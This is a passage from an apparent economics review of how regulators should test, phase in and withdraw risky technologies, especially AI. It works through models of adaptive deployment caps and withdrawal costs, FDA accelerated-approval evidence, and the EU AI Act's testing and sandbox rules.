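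Shavell also considers cases where each side knows something the other does not. For example, a developer may know how its model behaves, while the government knows which criminal groups are trying to misuse it. If the developer underestimates that threat, it will take too little care even when it expects to pay for all the damage. An upfront fee based on the government's estimate would charge the developer for the threat without requiring the government to reveal what it knows.

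## Limits on the speed of deployment

In the models so far, the regulator makes one final decision about each system after any test, either approving it for everyone or refusing it. It could instead let the developer expand in steps, for example to one million users this year and ten million next year if nothing goes wrong. Whether this works better depends on how people find out about harm.

A regulator can learn about an AI system by allowing wider use, since more users produce more evidence, but this means accepting some harm. It can also learn by holding use at its current scale while researchers keep studying the technology, though this means giving up some benefits.

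### When waiting reveals the risk

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Wider use doesn't reveal the danger any sooner, so a year without a disaster is equally strong evidence of safety at any level of adoption.

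In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should switch when the current gain from the new technology exceeds

(chance of a disaster now) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck).

The sectors with the least to lose adopt the new technology first, and adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

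A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their value. By the paper's formula, the first sectors should still adopt a faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years compared with 18 for a slower-growing one. Only the later, more dangerous sectors should wait longer. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the number of years depends on parameters nobody knows well.

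Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they count only part of the damage it could do. A tax on its use, set separately for each sector, would correct this. A simpler policy that bars the most dangerous sectors from using it until a fixed date would also help. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes charged after a disaster, partly because companies may not believe a government that threatens to impose them. After a disaster, every company that can switch back will already have done so, and the tax would change nothing.

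### When use reveals the risk

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on use. In this two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of the population using it, so no harm can be discovered if nobody uses it.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 100 per period if everyone uses it, but has a 50% chance of also doing harm. A smaller release reduces the benefit and the harm in proportion. There are two periods, which count equally. When people learn by waiting, assume that one period is enough to reveal the harm. The table shows the best size of release in the first period, with its total expected value in brackets.

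| How people learn | Can users switch back? | Possible harm of 180 | Possible harm of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | Everyone (60) | Everyone (45) |
| By use | No | 63% of people (26) | 45% of people (6) |
| By waiting | Yes | Everyone (60) | Nobody (50) |
| By waiting | No | Nobody (50) | Nobody (50) |

Without any learning, the regulator would release the technology to everyone if the possible harm were 180 and to nobody if it were 210. Learning by use makes release worthwhile even at 210, provided that users can switch back. Society expects to lose 5 in the first period and to gain 50 in the second. In general, full release is then best if

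µ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

where µ is the chance of harm, b the benefit, d the harm and δ the weight of the second period. (The January 2024 version has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof imply a plus.)

If users can't switch back, learning from use pushes the regulator towards partial adoption. An optimistic regulator holds some users back in case bad news arrives, while a mildly pessimistic one lets some users in to learn how well the system works.

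The two papers therefore differ more over where evidence comes from than over caution. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues take a third position, in which a tiny test is as informative as a full release. Gans thinks laboratory studies work best when the technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour once it is widely used. Learning about most AI systems probably involves both laboratory studies and observing the systems in use.

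### A cap that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period the developer chooses the technology's scale, which can stay the same or rise but never fall. A larger scale is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful.

Evidence can arrive as the scale rises or as time passes. The developer sees everything the regulator sees and may see more, but the regulator doesn't know how much more. The developer also likes risk more than society does, because its payoff is a convex function of society's. For example, it might receive all the gains but bear only a tenth of the losses.

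The regulator can attach any charge or subsidy to the developer's choices, including a charge so high that it amounts to a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period if it controlled the scale itself and had only its own evidence. It sets that scale as the limit and charges nothing below it. The limit rises after reassuring evidence and stays the same after a warning. A fixed waiting period written into law would be a cruder version of this policy.

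### A three-year example

A developer can run a system at a small, medium or large scale. The table shows what each scale is worth to society per year, in millions of dollars.

| Scale | If the system is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +10 | −10 |
| Medium | +20 | −50 |
| Large | +30 | −150 |

There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful. A harmful system has a 50% chance of producing a warning at the start of year two and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance at the start of year three. A safe system never produces one. The chance of a warning doesn't depend on the scale of deployment. Future years count as much as the present one.

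The regulator's best plan is to allow the small scale in year one, the medium scale in year two and the large scale in year three, and to stop expanding if a warning appears. The next table shows the value of the remaining years if the regulator follows this plan, and if it instead allows one step more or less in the current year.

| When the regulator reconsiders | Chance of harm | Keep the plan | One step more | One step less |
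|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20% | 29 | 21 | 25 |
| Year two, no warning | 11% | 27.8 | 20 | 25.6 |
| Year two, warning | 100% | −20 | −100 | Impossible |
| Year three, no warning | 6% | 19.4 | Impossible | 15.9 |
| Year three, first warning | 100% | −50 | −150 | Impossible |

The regulator never gains by changing the cap, because the cap only delays larger-scale deployment until there is more evidence, and the regulator wants that delay anyway. A ban on a finished ambitious system, by contrast, is hard to keep because it wastes something valuable.

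Without a cap, a developer with the same evidence would deploy at the large scale immediately, because it bears only a tenth of the losses. Society's expected loss would then be 18.

Learning from use can justify a faster start. If reaching the medium scale immediately revealed whether the system was harmful, allowing that scale in year one would be worth 42, the same as waiting until year two.

### The best worst-case guarantee

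No other system of charges and subsidies gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit (Theorem 1). The worst case covers everything the developer might know or learn, and every convex payoff it might have. In the example, the speed limit guarantees society 29.

The easier half of the proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than 29, the value of the regulator's own best plan. The developer might know exactly what the regulator knows, in which case the regulator could make the same choices itself that the developer would make under any other rule.

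The other half shows that the speed limit never gives society less. A developer that always expands up to the cap isn't acting on anything it secretly knows, so society still gets 29 on average. The result can change only if the developer holds back.

Holding back gives up gains if the system is safe and avoids losses if it is harmful. The developer counts the gains in full but only a tenth of the losses, so whenever it prefers to hold back, society does too. For example, the developer would skip a year at the small scale only if it put the chance of harm above 91%, while society would want to skip that year at anything above 50%.

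Over several periods, a developer may also hold back to see more evidence before taking a step it can't reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo show, by working backwards from the last period, that society gains at least as much from this caution as the developer does when both payoffs are put on a common scale.

If the developer knows from the start whether its system is safe, society does better than the guarantee. The developer follows the cap with a safe system and never releases a harmful one, so society's expected payoff is 0.8 × 60 = 48. Without a cap, this developer would take a safe system straight to the large scale, and the expected payoff would be 72. The cap lowers the expected payoff by 24 here because it protects against a developer that knows less.

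### When a rule is time-consistent

Koh and Sanguanmoo check the regulator's rule after every possible history, including histories that the rule itself should have prevented. Earlier payments count as sunk. The rule is time-consistent if, at each of these points, no replacement for the rest of it would be

- at least as good for society whatever the developer knows and whatever its payoff, and
- strictly better in at least one case.

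They name three ways a rule can fail. First, the developer may expand or hold back to influence what the regulator does later. Second, the regulator may learn that it can't be facing one kind of developer it was guarding against, so part of the rule no longer has a purpose. Third, once the technology has reached a larger scale, the regulator may no longer want to do what it planned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 2 that if there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee, ignoring payments that don't affect anyone's choices. The proof rules out adding charges or subsidies below the cap.

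Charging developers to expand weakens the guarantee, because a developer with very little at stake might give up a safe and useful expansion to avoid even a small fee, and society would lose the benefit.

Subsidies for expanding can leave the guarantee intact, but the regulator won't want to keep paying them. Suppose it promises the developer 4 for reaching the small scale in year one. A developer that knows its system is harmful would lose 1 a year for three years by releasing it, so a subsidy of 4 makes release worthwhile, and society loses 30. Dropping the subsidy prevents this and never makes society worse off, because it can only lead the developer to hold back more, and the developer holds back only when doing so benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this argument to the last period and work backwards until only the plain cap is left.

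This definition of time consistency is easier to satisfy than the one Guerreiro and colleagues use for their sequential policy. Their regulator has a single set of beliefs and at each stage chooses the option with the highest expected value. The regulator here replaces its rule only with one that is at least as good against every possible developer.

Suppose the regulator in the example is 90% sure that the developer knows whether its system is safe, and sees a 10% chance that the developer knows no more than the regulator does. Removing the cap would be worth 63 on average, and keeping it would be worth about 46. The cap still counts as time-consistent, because removing it would be worse if the developer were uninformed. But a regulator that wanted the highest average result would remove the cap in this example whenever it was more than about 66% sure that the developer knew whether its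 system was safe.

The formal condition also uses only the regulator's own evidence, not what the regulator might infer from the developer's behaviour. A regulator that saw a developer stop well below the cap might suspect bad news and lower the cap. A developer that expected this reaction might expand just to avoid looking worried. The theorem doesn't show what would happen in that case.

A regulator's threat to reject a finished system that has passed its test fails under either definition, because approving the system is better for society no matter which kind of developer built it.

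### The earlier result on sandboxes

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), also recommends a hard cap on development, but adds a fixed entry fee. This combination has the best worst-case guarantee in the paper's model, where the developer learns only by developing the technology further. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing extra for further work, so it stays free to react to bad news.

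The limit protects against "weak optimism", in which the developer is confident enough to continue but not confident enough for continuing to be in society's interest. In the three-year example, a developer that put the chance of harm at 60% would still expect to earn 3 a year from the large scale, while society would lose 78. Without an upper limit on scale, some patterns of learning keep the developer just optimistic enough to continue, and society's losses can grow without bound.

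Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this rule to a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test new products under lighter rules. By 2020, regulators in over 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology. If the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with its evidence, much like the speed limit. The 2026 paper adds learning by waiting and the result on time consistency.

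It also removes a fee that could make the rule hard to keep. In the earlier paper, the regulator values the money it collects, so it sets the limit where the combined payoff of society and the developer is highest, then charges the developer a fee equal to its share. With the same three scales over a single year, a 25% chance of harm and no warnings, society expects 5 from the small scale and 2.5 from the medium one, while the developer expects 7.25 and 13.75. The combined payoff is highest at the medium scale, so the regulator sets the limit there and charges 13.75. But once it has the money, it would rather cut the limit to the small scale. A developer that expected this would refuse to pay the full fee. In the newer model, payments don't count towards the regulator's payoff, so this temptation disappears.

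### What the cap depends on

The speed limit works only if the regulator can enforce it. In the theorem, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite. In the example, a developer that knows its system is safe would gain 30 by going straight to the large scale. A fine would therefore have to exceed 30 if the regulator caught every violation, or 300 if it caught one in ten. A company might not have that much. Threatening to keep the system small afterwards wouldn't help, because the scale can't fall and the regulator's best response is to set a new cap from whatever scale the developer has reached.

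The regulator also has to be able to measure scale. Users are fairly easy to count, but one user might run thousands of copies of an AI agent. One possible measure for AI, suggested in the 2024 paper, is the amount of computing used in training, although that amount doesn't track risk closely.

The 2026 model also assumes that the available evidence depends on the current date and scale, but not on how long the technology has been at that scale. Under this assumption, a system that reaches ten million users this morning provides as much evidence as one that has had ten million users for three years. This is a poor description of harms that build up slowly, such as political polarization, because a regulator may need to see several years of use at one scale before it allows the next.

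The requirement of finitely many scales is much milder. It applies only to Theorem 2, and a regulator could meet it by counting users in thousands.

The assumption about the developer's payoff is the most restrictive. If that payoff always rises and falls with society's, the developer loses at least a little whenever society loses. But in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can earn money from a system that does far more harm than good. The theorems don't cover this case, but the cap may still work, because a developer that profits from every release will always expand up to the cap, and society will get its 29.

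The guarantee fails if harm is profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. If only harmful systems were profitable, a developer would release them up to the cap and keep safe ones off the market. Under the same rule, society's expected loss would then be 19.

Waiting can give people time to reduce a harm as well as to learn about it, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo relax their model to let a harmful technology become beneficial over time, which is less likely at larger scales. The best plan changes, but both theorems still hold.

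### Whether this solves the design problem

If scale means the number of users, the speed limit mostly avoids the problem of overly ambitious designs. The developer in the model chooses only how far to expand one technology, whose design is already fixed, as it is in the May 2026 version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues.

A developer that chose first would still have a reason to build the ambitious design. The regulator would set the best release path for whichever system it received, and the developer would compare its expected profits from the two paths.

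A speed limit could change this comparison as a side effect if it delayed sales of the ambitious system for long enough. Developers could believe that the regulator would enforce the delay as long as the regulator needed the time to learn. But the best delay for learning may be too short to change the developer's choice, or long enough to discourage a design that society would prefer.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow scale to mean how far the technology's development has progressed. The cap then applies during development, before the developer has spent all the money. This comes closer to solving the problem, because a regulator can have good reason to stop an ambitious project early even if it would want to approve the finished system.

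But the regulator then needs power over development as well as release, and a measure of scale that differs between the two designs. If both designs use the same amount of computing, a cap on computing won't steer the developer towards the modest one.

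## Withdrawing approval after release

A speed limit can stop a system from spreading further, but Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reduce the use of a system that has already spread. The ordinary rules for testing and release depend on the regulator being able to withdraw a system later. Under those rules, the regulator should sometimes approve a system for everyone despite a 50% chance that it will turn out harmful, which only makes sense if the regulator really will withdraw a harmful system.

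A regulator may hesitate to withdraw approval after a system's release because people may depend on the system, removing it may be expensive, and withdrawal may look like an admission that the approval was a mistake. But if developers expect the regulator to withdraw approval after they have spent heavily on a system, they may not build it at all.

### When removal costs more than it saves

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) model a regulator that allows or blocks an activity before its effects are clear. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns after one period how much society gains or loses from it, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost.

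Let w be society's gain per year, which is negative for a harmful system. Let k be the cost of removal and T the number of years the system would otherwise stay in use. The regulator should withdraw the system if

w < −k/T.

If w is between −k/T and 0, the system does more harm than good, but removing it would be even worse. The regulator will regret approving the system but leave it in place.

For example, suppose a system is equally likely to bring society a gain of $60 million a year or a loss of $120 million a year. One year of use reveals which, and the system would then stay in use for three more years.

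| Cost of removal | Regulator's response to bad news | Value of approving the system |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Withdraw | 40 |
| 120 | Withdraw | 0 |
| 200 | Withdraw | −40 |
| 400 | Leave in use | −120 |

If removal costs 40, society expects to lose 30 in the first year. It then has an equal chance of gaining 180 over the next three years or paying 40 to remove the system, so the expected total is −30 + 90 − 20 = 40.

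If removal costs 200, developers can believe that the regulator will withdraw a harmful system, because withdrawal prevents a loss of 360. Approval is still a mistake, since society has a 50% chance of paying for the removal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and removal costs more than a threshold, which is 120 here. The threshold rises if the system would stay in use for longer or if its effects are more uncertain.

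When evidence of harm arrives late, withdrawal is less attractive because removing the system costs more and prevents less harm. Suppose a system with a five-year life does 30 units of net harm a year. After one year, removal costs 40 and prevents 120 of harm, so the regulator should withdraw the system. After three years, more people have built their work around it, so removal costs 80, but only 60 of harm is left to prevent. The regulator should then leave the system in use, even though it is as harmful as before.

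A regulator that dreads admitting a mistake acts as if removing a system did more harm than it does. Suppose removal would cause 40 units of loss and prevent 60 units of harm, a net gain to society of 20. An official who counts the embarrassment as a further loss of 25 will leave the system in use, because that loss exceeds the gain. Calling the approval provisional from the start may help, because withdrawing it later then doesn't contradict the original decision.

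### Developers can make removal harder

The cost of removal also depends on how the developer builds and sells the system. Suppose the developer in the table earns 80 a year whether or not the system is harmful, and pays for its removal. If removal costs 40, the developer expects to earn 80 + ½ × 240 − ½ × 40 = 180. If the developer could raise that cost to 400, the regulator would never withdraw the system. The developer would then earn 320, and society's result would fall from 40 to −120.

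Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm facing a regulator that cannot commit in advance makes removal at least as hard as would be best for society. A regulator that expects this may have to refuse a system that it would have approved if removal had stayed easy. It could threaten to withdraw any system that is needlessly hard to remove, but it may be unable to describe in advance what counts as needless.

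Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 and later began to integrate the two platforms, making a break-up more expensive. The European Commission had approved the purchase partly because it thought integration would be technically difficult. It later fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information.

A regulator that cared only about consumers would ignore removal costs that fell on the developer, so the developer could not deter withdrawal by raising them. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that the firm would then try to raise the costs that fall on other people. An AI developer might do this by encouraging customers to rebuild their work around the system as quickly as possible.

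The threat of withdrawal can also lead a firm to act more responsibly. If only the firm knows how harmful its product is, it may do so to persuade the regulator to keep the product on the market. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest this as a reason for WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages. In their model, the threat works this way if the firm earns more when its product is better for society. When harmful products are the most profitable, their makers have the strongest reason to imitate responsible firms, so the regulator learns nothing from good behaviour.

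### When developers fear a reversal

A system has a 70% chance of bringing society 50 a year, a 15% chance of costing it 45 a year and a 15% chance of costing it 75 a year. As before, one year of use reveals which case is true, and three more years of use would follow. The developer earns 10 a year in every case, and a withdrawal would cost it 120. In both bad cases, leaving the system in use for those three years would cost society more than 120, so the regulator will withdraw it.

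The developer therefore expects to earn 10 + 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 120 = −5, so it doesn't release the system. Society loses a system that would have been worth 86 on average, even after paying for possible removal. The table shows what the regulator could do about this.

| Policy | Developer's expected profit | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw in both bad cases | −5, so no release | 0 |
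| Promise never to review the approval | 40 | 68 |
| Promise to withdraw only in the worst case | 17.5 | 83.75 |
| Pay the developer 5 on release, withdraw in both bad cases | 0 | 86 |

Paying the developer works best because the regulator can still withdraw the system whenever that is worthwhile. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider paying compensation only after a withdrawal. In this example, the compensation would have to be about 17. But a regulator could be tempted not to pay once it had withdrawn the system. Paying on release avoids that problem, though governments may not like paying companies to launch risky products.

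The two promises in the table work only if the regulator can bind itself, because it will want to break them after bad news. Developers now doubt that the regulator will be lenient enough to leave a bad system approved, whereas in the earlier problem they doubted that it would be tough enough to refuse a good one. Ottaviani and Wickelgren think that a promise never to review an approval is easier to enforce than a promise to use a lenient standard, because outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed itself but can't easily tell which standard it applied.

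A promise never to revisit an approval makes sense only if the system would be worth releasing even if nobody could withdraw it, and if it benefits people other than the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer collects everything the system is worth to users and bears almost none of the harm to others. Under that assumption, the developer always earns at least as much as society gains, so fear of a reversal can't deter it from building something society would want. Deterrence becomes a more serious problem when users keep much of the value, for example because competition keeps prices low.

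### When to abandon, approve and withdraw

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, one period of use reveals everything about a product. Henry and colleagues study a case where evidence arrives gradually, both before and after launch. Testing before launch costs money. Evidence after launch is free, but people may be harmed while it accumulates.

The decision depends on q, the current probability that the product is good for society. Henry and colleagues find that the best policy has three thresholds:

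- abandon the product if q falls to s before launch
- approve it if q rises to S
- withdraw it if q falls to z after launch.

The withdrawal threshold lies between the other two, so s ≤ z ≤ S.

Suppose a good product brings society 1 a year of benefit, a bad one does 1 a year of harm, and testing costs 0.05 a year. The regulator discounts the future at 10% a year. Evidence arrives slowly, so ten years of it would typically multiply the odds of the correct answer by about four. Solving the model with these figures gives thresholds of about 9% for abandoning the product, 61% for approving it and 25% for withdrawing it.

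With these figures, a product with a 40% chance of being good is more likely to do harm than good. The regulator should refuse to approve it, but should leave it on sale if it has already been released, because withdrawal is final in this model and keeping the product on sale produces more evidence, which may be favourable. So a regulator that leaves a doubtful product on the market isn't necessarily weak or afraid to admit a mistake. If the developer could keep testing a withdrawn product and bring it back later, the regulator would have less reason to delay withdrawal.

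### Liability, withdrawal orders and authorization

Henry and colleagues then let a firm run and pay for the tests, and compare three ways of regulating the firm. They assume the regulator can commit to its rules.

Under liability, the firm pays damages for as long as it sells a bad product. Making it pay for all the damage leads to the best outcome if it collects the whole value of a good product. If other people share the benefits, full liability makes the firm give up too early.

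Suppose the firm in the example earns 0.6 a year. If the product is bad, other people lose 1.6 a year, so society loses 1 overall. Damages of 1.2 a year would make the firm withdraw at the right point, 25%, because its own gain or loss would then be 60% of society's, whether the product is good or bad. But the firm still pays the full cost of testing, so it would abandon the product at about 13% when it should wait until 9%, and launch at about 59% when it should wait until 61%. Henry and colleagues find that the best level of damages is always below the full harm when other people share the benefits.

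With a withdrawal order, the regulator removes the product once the evidence is bad enough but doesn't charge the firm for past harm. The firm therefore has more to gain from a launch than it would under liability with the same withdrawal threshold, so it tests for longer before giving up. It also has reason to collect good evidence before launching, since a product that starts further from the threshold is likely to stay on sale longer.

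Under authorization, the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, while the firm still decides when to stop testing. In the example, where the regulator uses thresholds of 61% and 25%, a firm that collects less than about 45% of a good product's value stops too early. A firm that collects more keeps testing unpromising products for too long, because it won't bear the losses if they turn out badly.

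### Why authorization should be lenient

If the firm stops testing too soon, the regulator should approve products on weaker evidence and withdraw them later than it otherwise would. Moving the approval threshold slightly below 61% does society almost no harm, because the value of the decision barely changes near the best threshold. It also leads some firms to continue tests they would have abandoned, which benefits society. Lowering the withdrawal threshold has a similar effect.

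Henry and colleagues show that when a firm tests for too long, adding some liability works better than making the approval and withdrawal standards stricter, because it discourages excessive testing while leaving both standards at their best levels. They therefore conclude that authorization should be lenient whenever it departs from those levels. In their model without liability, strict standards are best for firms that collect most of the benefit. The developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is closer to that kind of firm, so Henry and colleagues' paper isn't a general argument for lenient AI licensing.

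The lenient standards also work only if the regulator can commit to them. Suppose the regulator promises to leave a product on sale until q falls to 20%. When q falls to 24%, the firm has already done its testing, and the regulator would prefer to withdraw the product immediately. A firm that expects this won't do the extra testing the promise was meant to encourage.

The combination with liability is easier to keep because the regulator uses the thresholds it would choose anyway, and the courts deal with the firm's incentive to test too much. Liability is therefore useful even where approval already controls what reaches the market, as long as the firm can pay the damages.

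US courts have disagreed about whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled that it did in a 2008 case about medical devices, but that it did not in a 2009 case about drug labels. Henry and colleagues would grant this protection only when a good product brings large benefits to people other than the firm, as a vaccine does in a pandemic.

Aviation offers some support for lenient authorization. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many parts of their own aircraft, and a 2015 audit found that one company had approved 90% of the design decisions for its aircraft. The agency also rarely grounds planes. This shows that regulators are lenient, but not whether they are lenient to the right degree. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed, one in Indonesia and one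 in Ethiopia.

### When the regulator can act only after launch

Figueroa and colleagues remove the approval stage, so the regulator depends on its power to investigate, fine and ban products already on sale. To show how investigating harm can lose out to developing products, they mention an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources but did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

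In their model, the firm doesn't investigate if the regulator will act efficiently later, but the threat of an inefficient ban can make it investigate. In one set of examples, a product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm. If its expected harm is 1.65, society should allow it even without further evidence, because its total value is 2. But this regulator ignores the firm's profit, so it wants to ban any product whose harm remains unknown. That makes the threat credible, and the firm investigates to avoid the ban if fines for proven harm aren't too high.

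The best available rules then lead the firm to spend 38% of its resources on investigation, compared with 43% in the efficient solution. When expected harm is 1.49 or less, the firm's investigation isn't worth the unjustified bans, so the best rules leave all investigation to the regulator.

Competition can make the discovery of harm more or less likely. In another example, a firm without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources on investigating harm. Two firms competing for the whole market spend nothing on it if the better-funded product is very likely to win. If luck plays a much larger part in which product wins, each firm spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm rises to 52%.

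### What happened to medicines approved early

Drug regulation provides evidence on how quickly a regulator reverses itself. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as shrinking tumours, but must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use of the drug.

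*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed all 167 cancer drug uses that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had received full approval, 31 had lost their approval, and 34 were still waiting for a decision. The median time from accelerated approval was 3.8 years to withdrawal and 3.1 years to full approval.

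These figures include the time needed to run the trial. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, separated out the delay after negative results for five uses that failed their trials. They also used the health records of 4,342 patients to measure how often doctors chose these drugs when starting a new treatment.

| Drug and cancer | Time from published failure to withdrawal | Share of new treatments before publication | Share after publication |
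|---|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, breast | 3 months | 24% | 9% |
| Nivolumab, liver | 22 months | 56% | 20% |
| Atezolizumab, bladder | 3 years | 40% | 13% |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach | 3 years | 71% | 39% |

The fifth use, nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, lost its approval four months before the trial was published. Across all five, the drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5% before publication to 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Many doctors evidently didn't wait for the regulator, although newer treatments may explain part of the fall. Parikh and colleagues could study only five uses, so the delays may not be typical.

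The delays are still striking because removal should have caused fairly little disruption. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*, a study by the drug company Amgen, explains that the FDA can withdraw one use of a drug without taking the drug off the market. The five uses involved only three drugs, and all three remained available for other patients. Dependence on the product therefore can't fully explain the delays, but the figures don't show how much was due to legal procedure, reluctance to admit a mistake or doubts about the evidence.

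Companies usually gave up approval voluntarily after discussions with the FDA or a bad review by its advisers. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues found that only two of the 31 withdrawals required a formal hearing or appeal. The threat of withdrawal was therefore believable enough that the FDA rarely had to carry it out.

Reversals have been rarer for non-cancer drugs. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but the agency withdrew only one use for lack of evidence that it worked, and that took more than eleven years.

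### Starting the follow-up before approval

A company can sell its drug while the confirmatory trial is under way, so it has little reason to hurry the trial if it expects bad results. In a quarter of the 133 cancer cases that the FDA had decided by August 2024, the trial hadn't started when the drug received accelerated approval. For drugs that later lost their approval, withdrawal took a median of 7.3 years if the trial hadn't started at the time of approval and 3.8 years if it had.

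Successful drugs show a similar difference. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the trial had already begun and 5.6 years if it hadn't. Starting early probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all, because trials of drugs with larger benefits also finished sooner, and the makers of those drugs may have been keener to begin.

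In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. The timing matters because a company will do a good deal to get approval, but after approval the regulator has to threaten to remove a product that patients are already using to get the trial done.

It is too early to judge the reform by the number of withdrawals, but the backlog of unconfirmed approvals remains considerable. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined early approvals based on trials without a comparison group. Of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for completing their confirmatory trials.

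Pressure to approve quickly may also lead to more withdrawals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff challenged the data. The pattern could mean that officials approve drugs with unresolved problems to meet the deadline, or that difficult drugs take longer to review.

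### What carries over to AI

The case for starting follow-up studies before approval also applies to AI, because a developer whose system is already on sale has the same reason as a drug company to delay unwelcome evidence. But the studies would be harder to design. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. If an AI system makes politics more polarized, it affects people who have never used it, so comparing users with non-users could miss most of the harm. Releasing the system in some regions before others would allow a better comparison, though its effects could still spread between regions.

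We also shouldn't expect AI users to react to bad news as doctors did in the years before the FDA acted. Doctors who learned that a drug didn't work had patients to protect, but people who learn that a useful AI system harms others can keep using it without being harmed themselves. The regulator would therefore have to do more to reduce the system's use.

Speed also matters more for AI, because developers often replace their leading models within months. A withdrawal process that took 3.8 years would usually end after the model had gone out of use. Withdrawing any one version also does less good when that version would soon be replaced anyway. The regulator could address both problems by treating successive versions as one product, so that evidence against one version counted against the next unless the developer showed that it had fixed the fault.

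Removal itself can be much easier for an AI system than for a drug. Pills that patients have already taken can't be recovered, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off everywhere, restrict a dangerous use, or return customers to an earlier version. Published weights can't be recalled. If the new system is worth 100 a year to its users and the old one 80, users who go back lose only 20 a year, plus the trouble of switching. They can go back only if the developer has kept the old version running and they can still use it.

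Developers also have less to fear from a restriction that leaves the system profitable than from a complete withdrawal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that a promise not to review an approval becomes less valuable if the regulator can impose such restrictions later. The regulator can then respond to new evidence without wiping out the developer's investment. It also has less reason to ignore that evidence than if its only option were a disruptive removal.

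## Testing and approval of AI systems in law and practice

The European Union and the United States both have rules about testing frontier AI and some power to stop a release, but neither licenses it the way the FDA licenses drugs. Whether these rules can influence what developers build depends on who runs the tests, who can refuse a release, whether that decision comes before the developer has spent its money, and whether anyone can reverse a release.

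### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. It defines most of these by their use, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or judging who can repay a loan. Before selling such a system, a company must assess its risks, document how it works, check its accuracy and arrange for human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements.

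For most of the listed uses, the company does this check itself, and nobody outside the company decides whether the system may go on sale. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. These bodies can refuse a certificate.

National authorities have more power after release. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and they can demand changes even to a system that meets every requirement if it still poses a risk.

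The act also requires regulatory sandboxes for AI. The supervising authority can halt testing in a sandbox if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't face fines under the act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Because companies can enter a sandbox while developing a system, an authority can object before they have spent most of the development money. However, entry is voluntary, and a good final report does not license the system.

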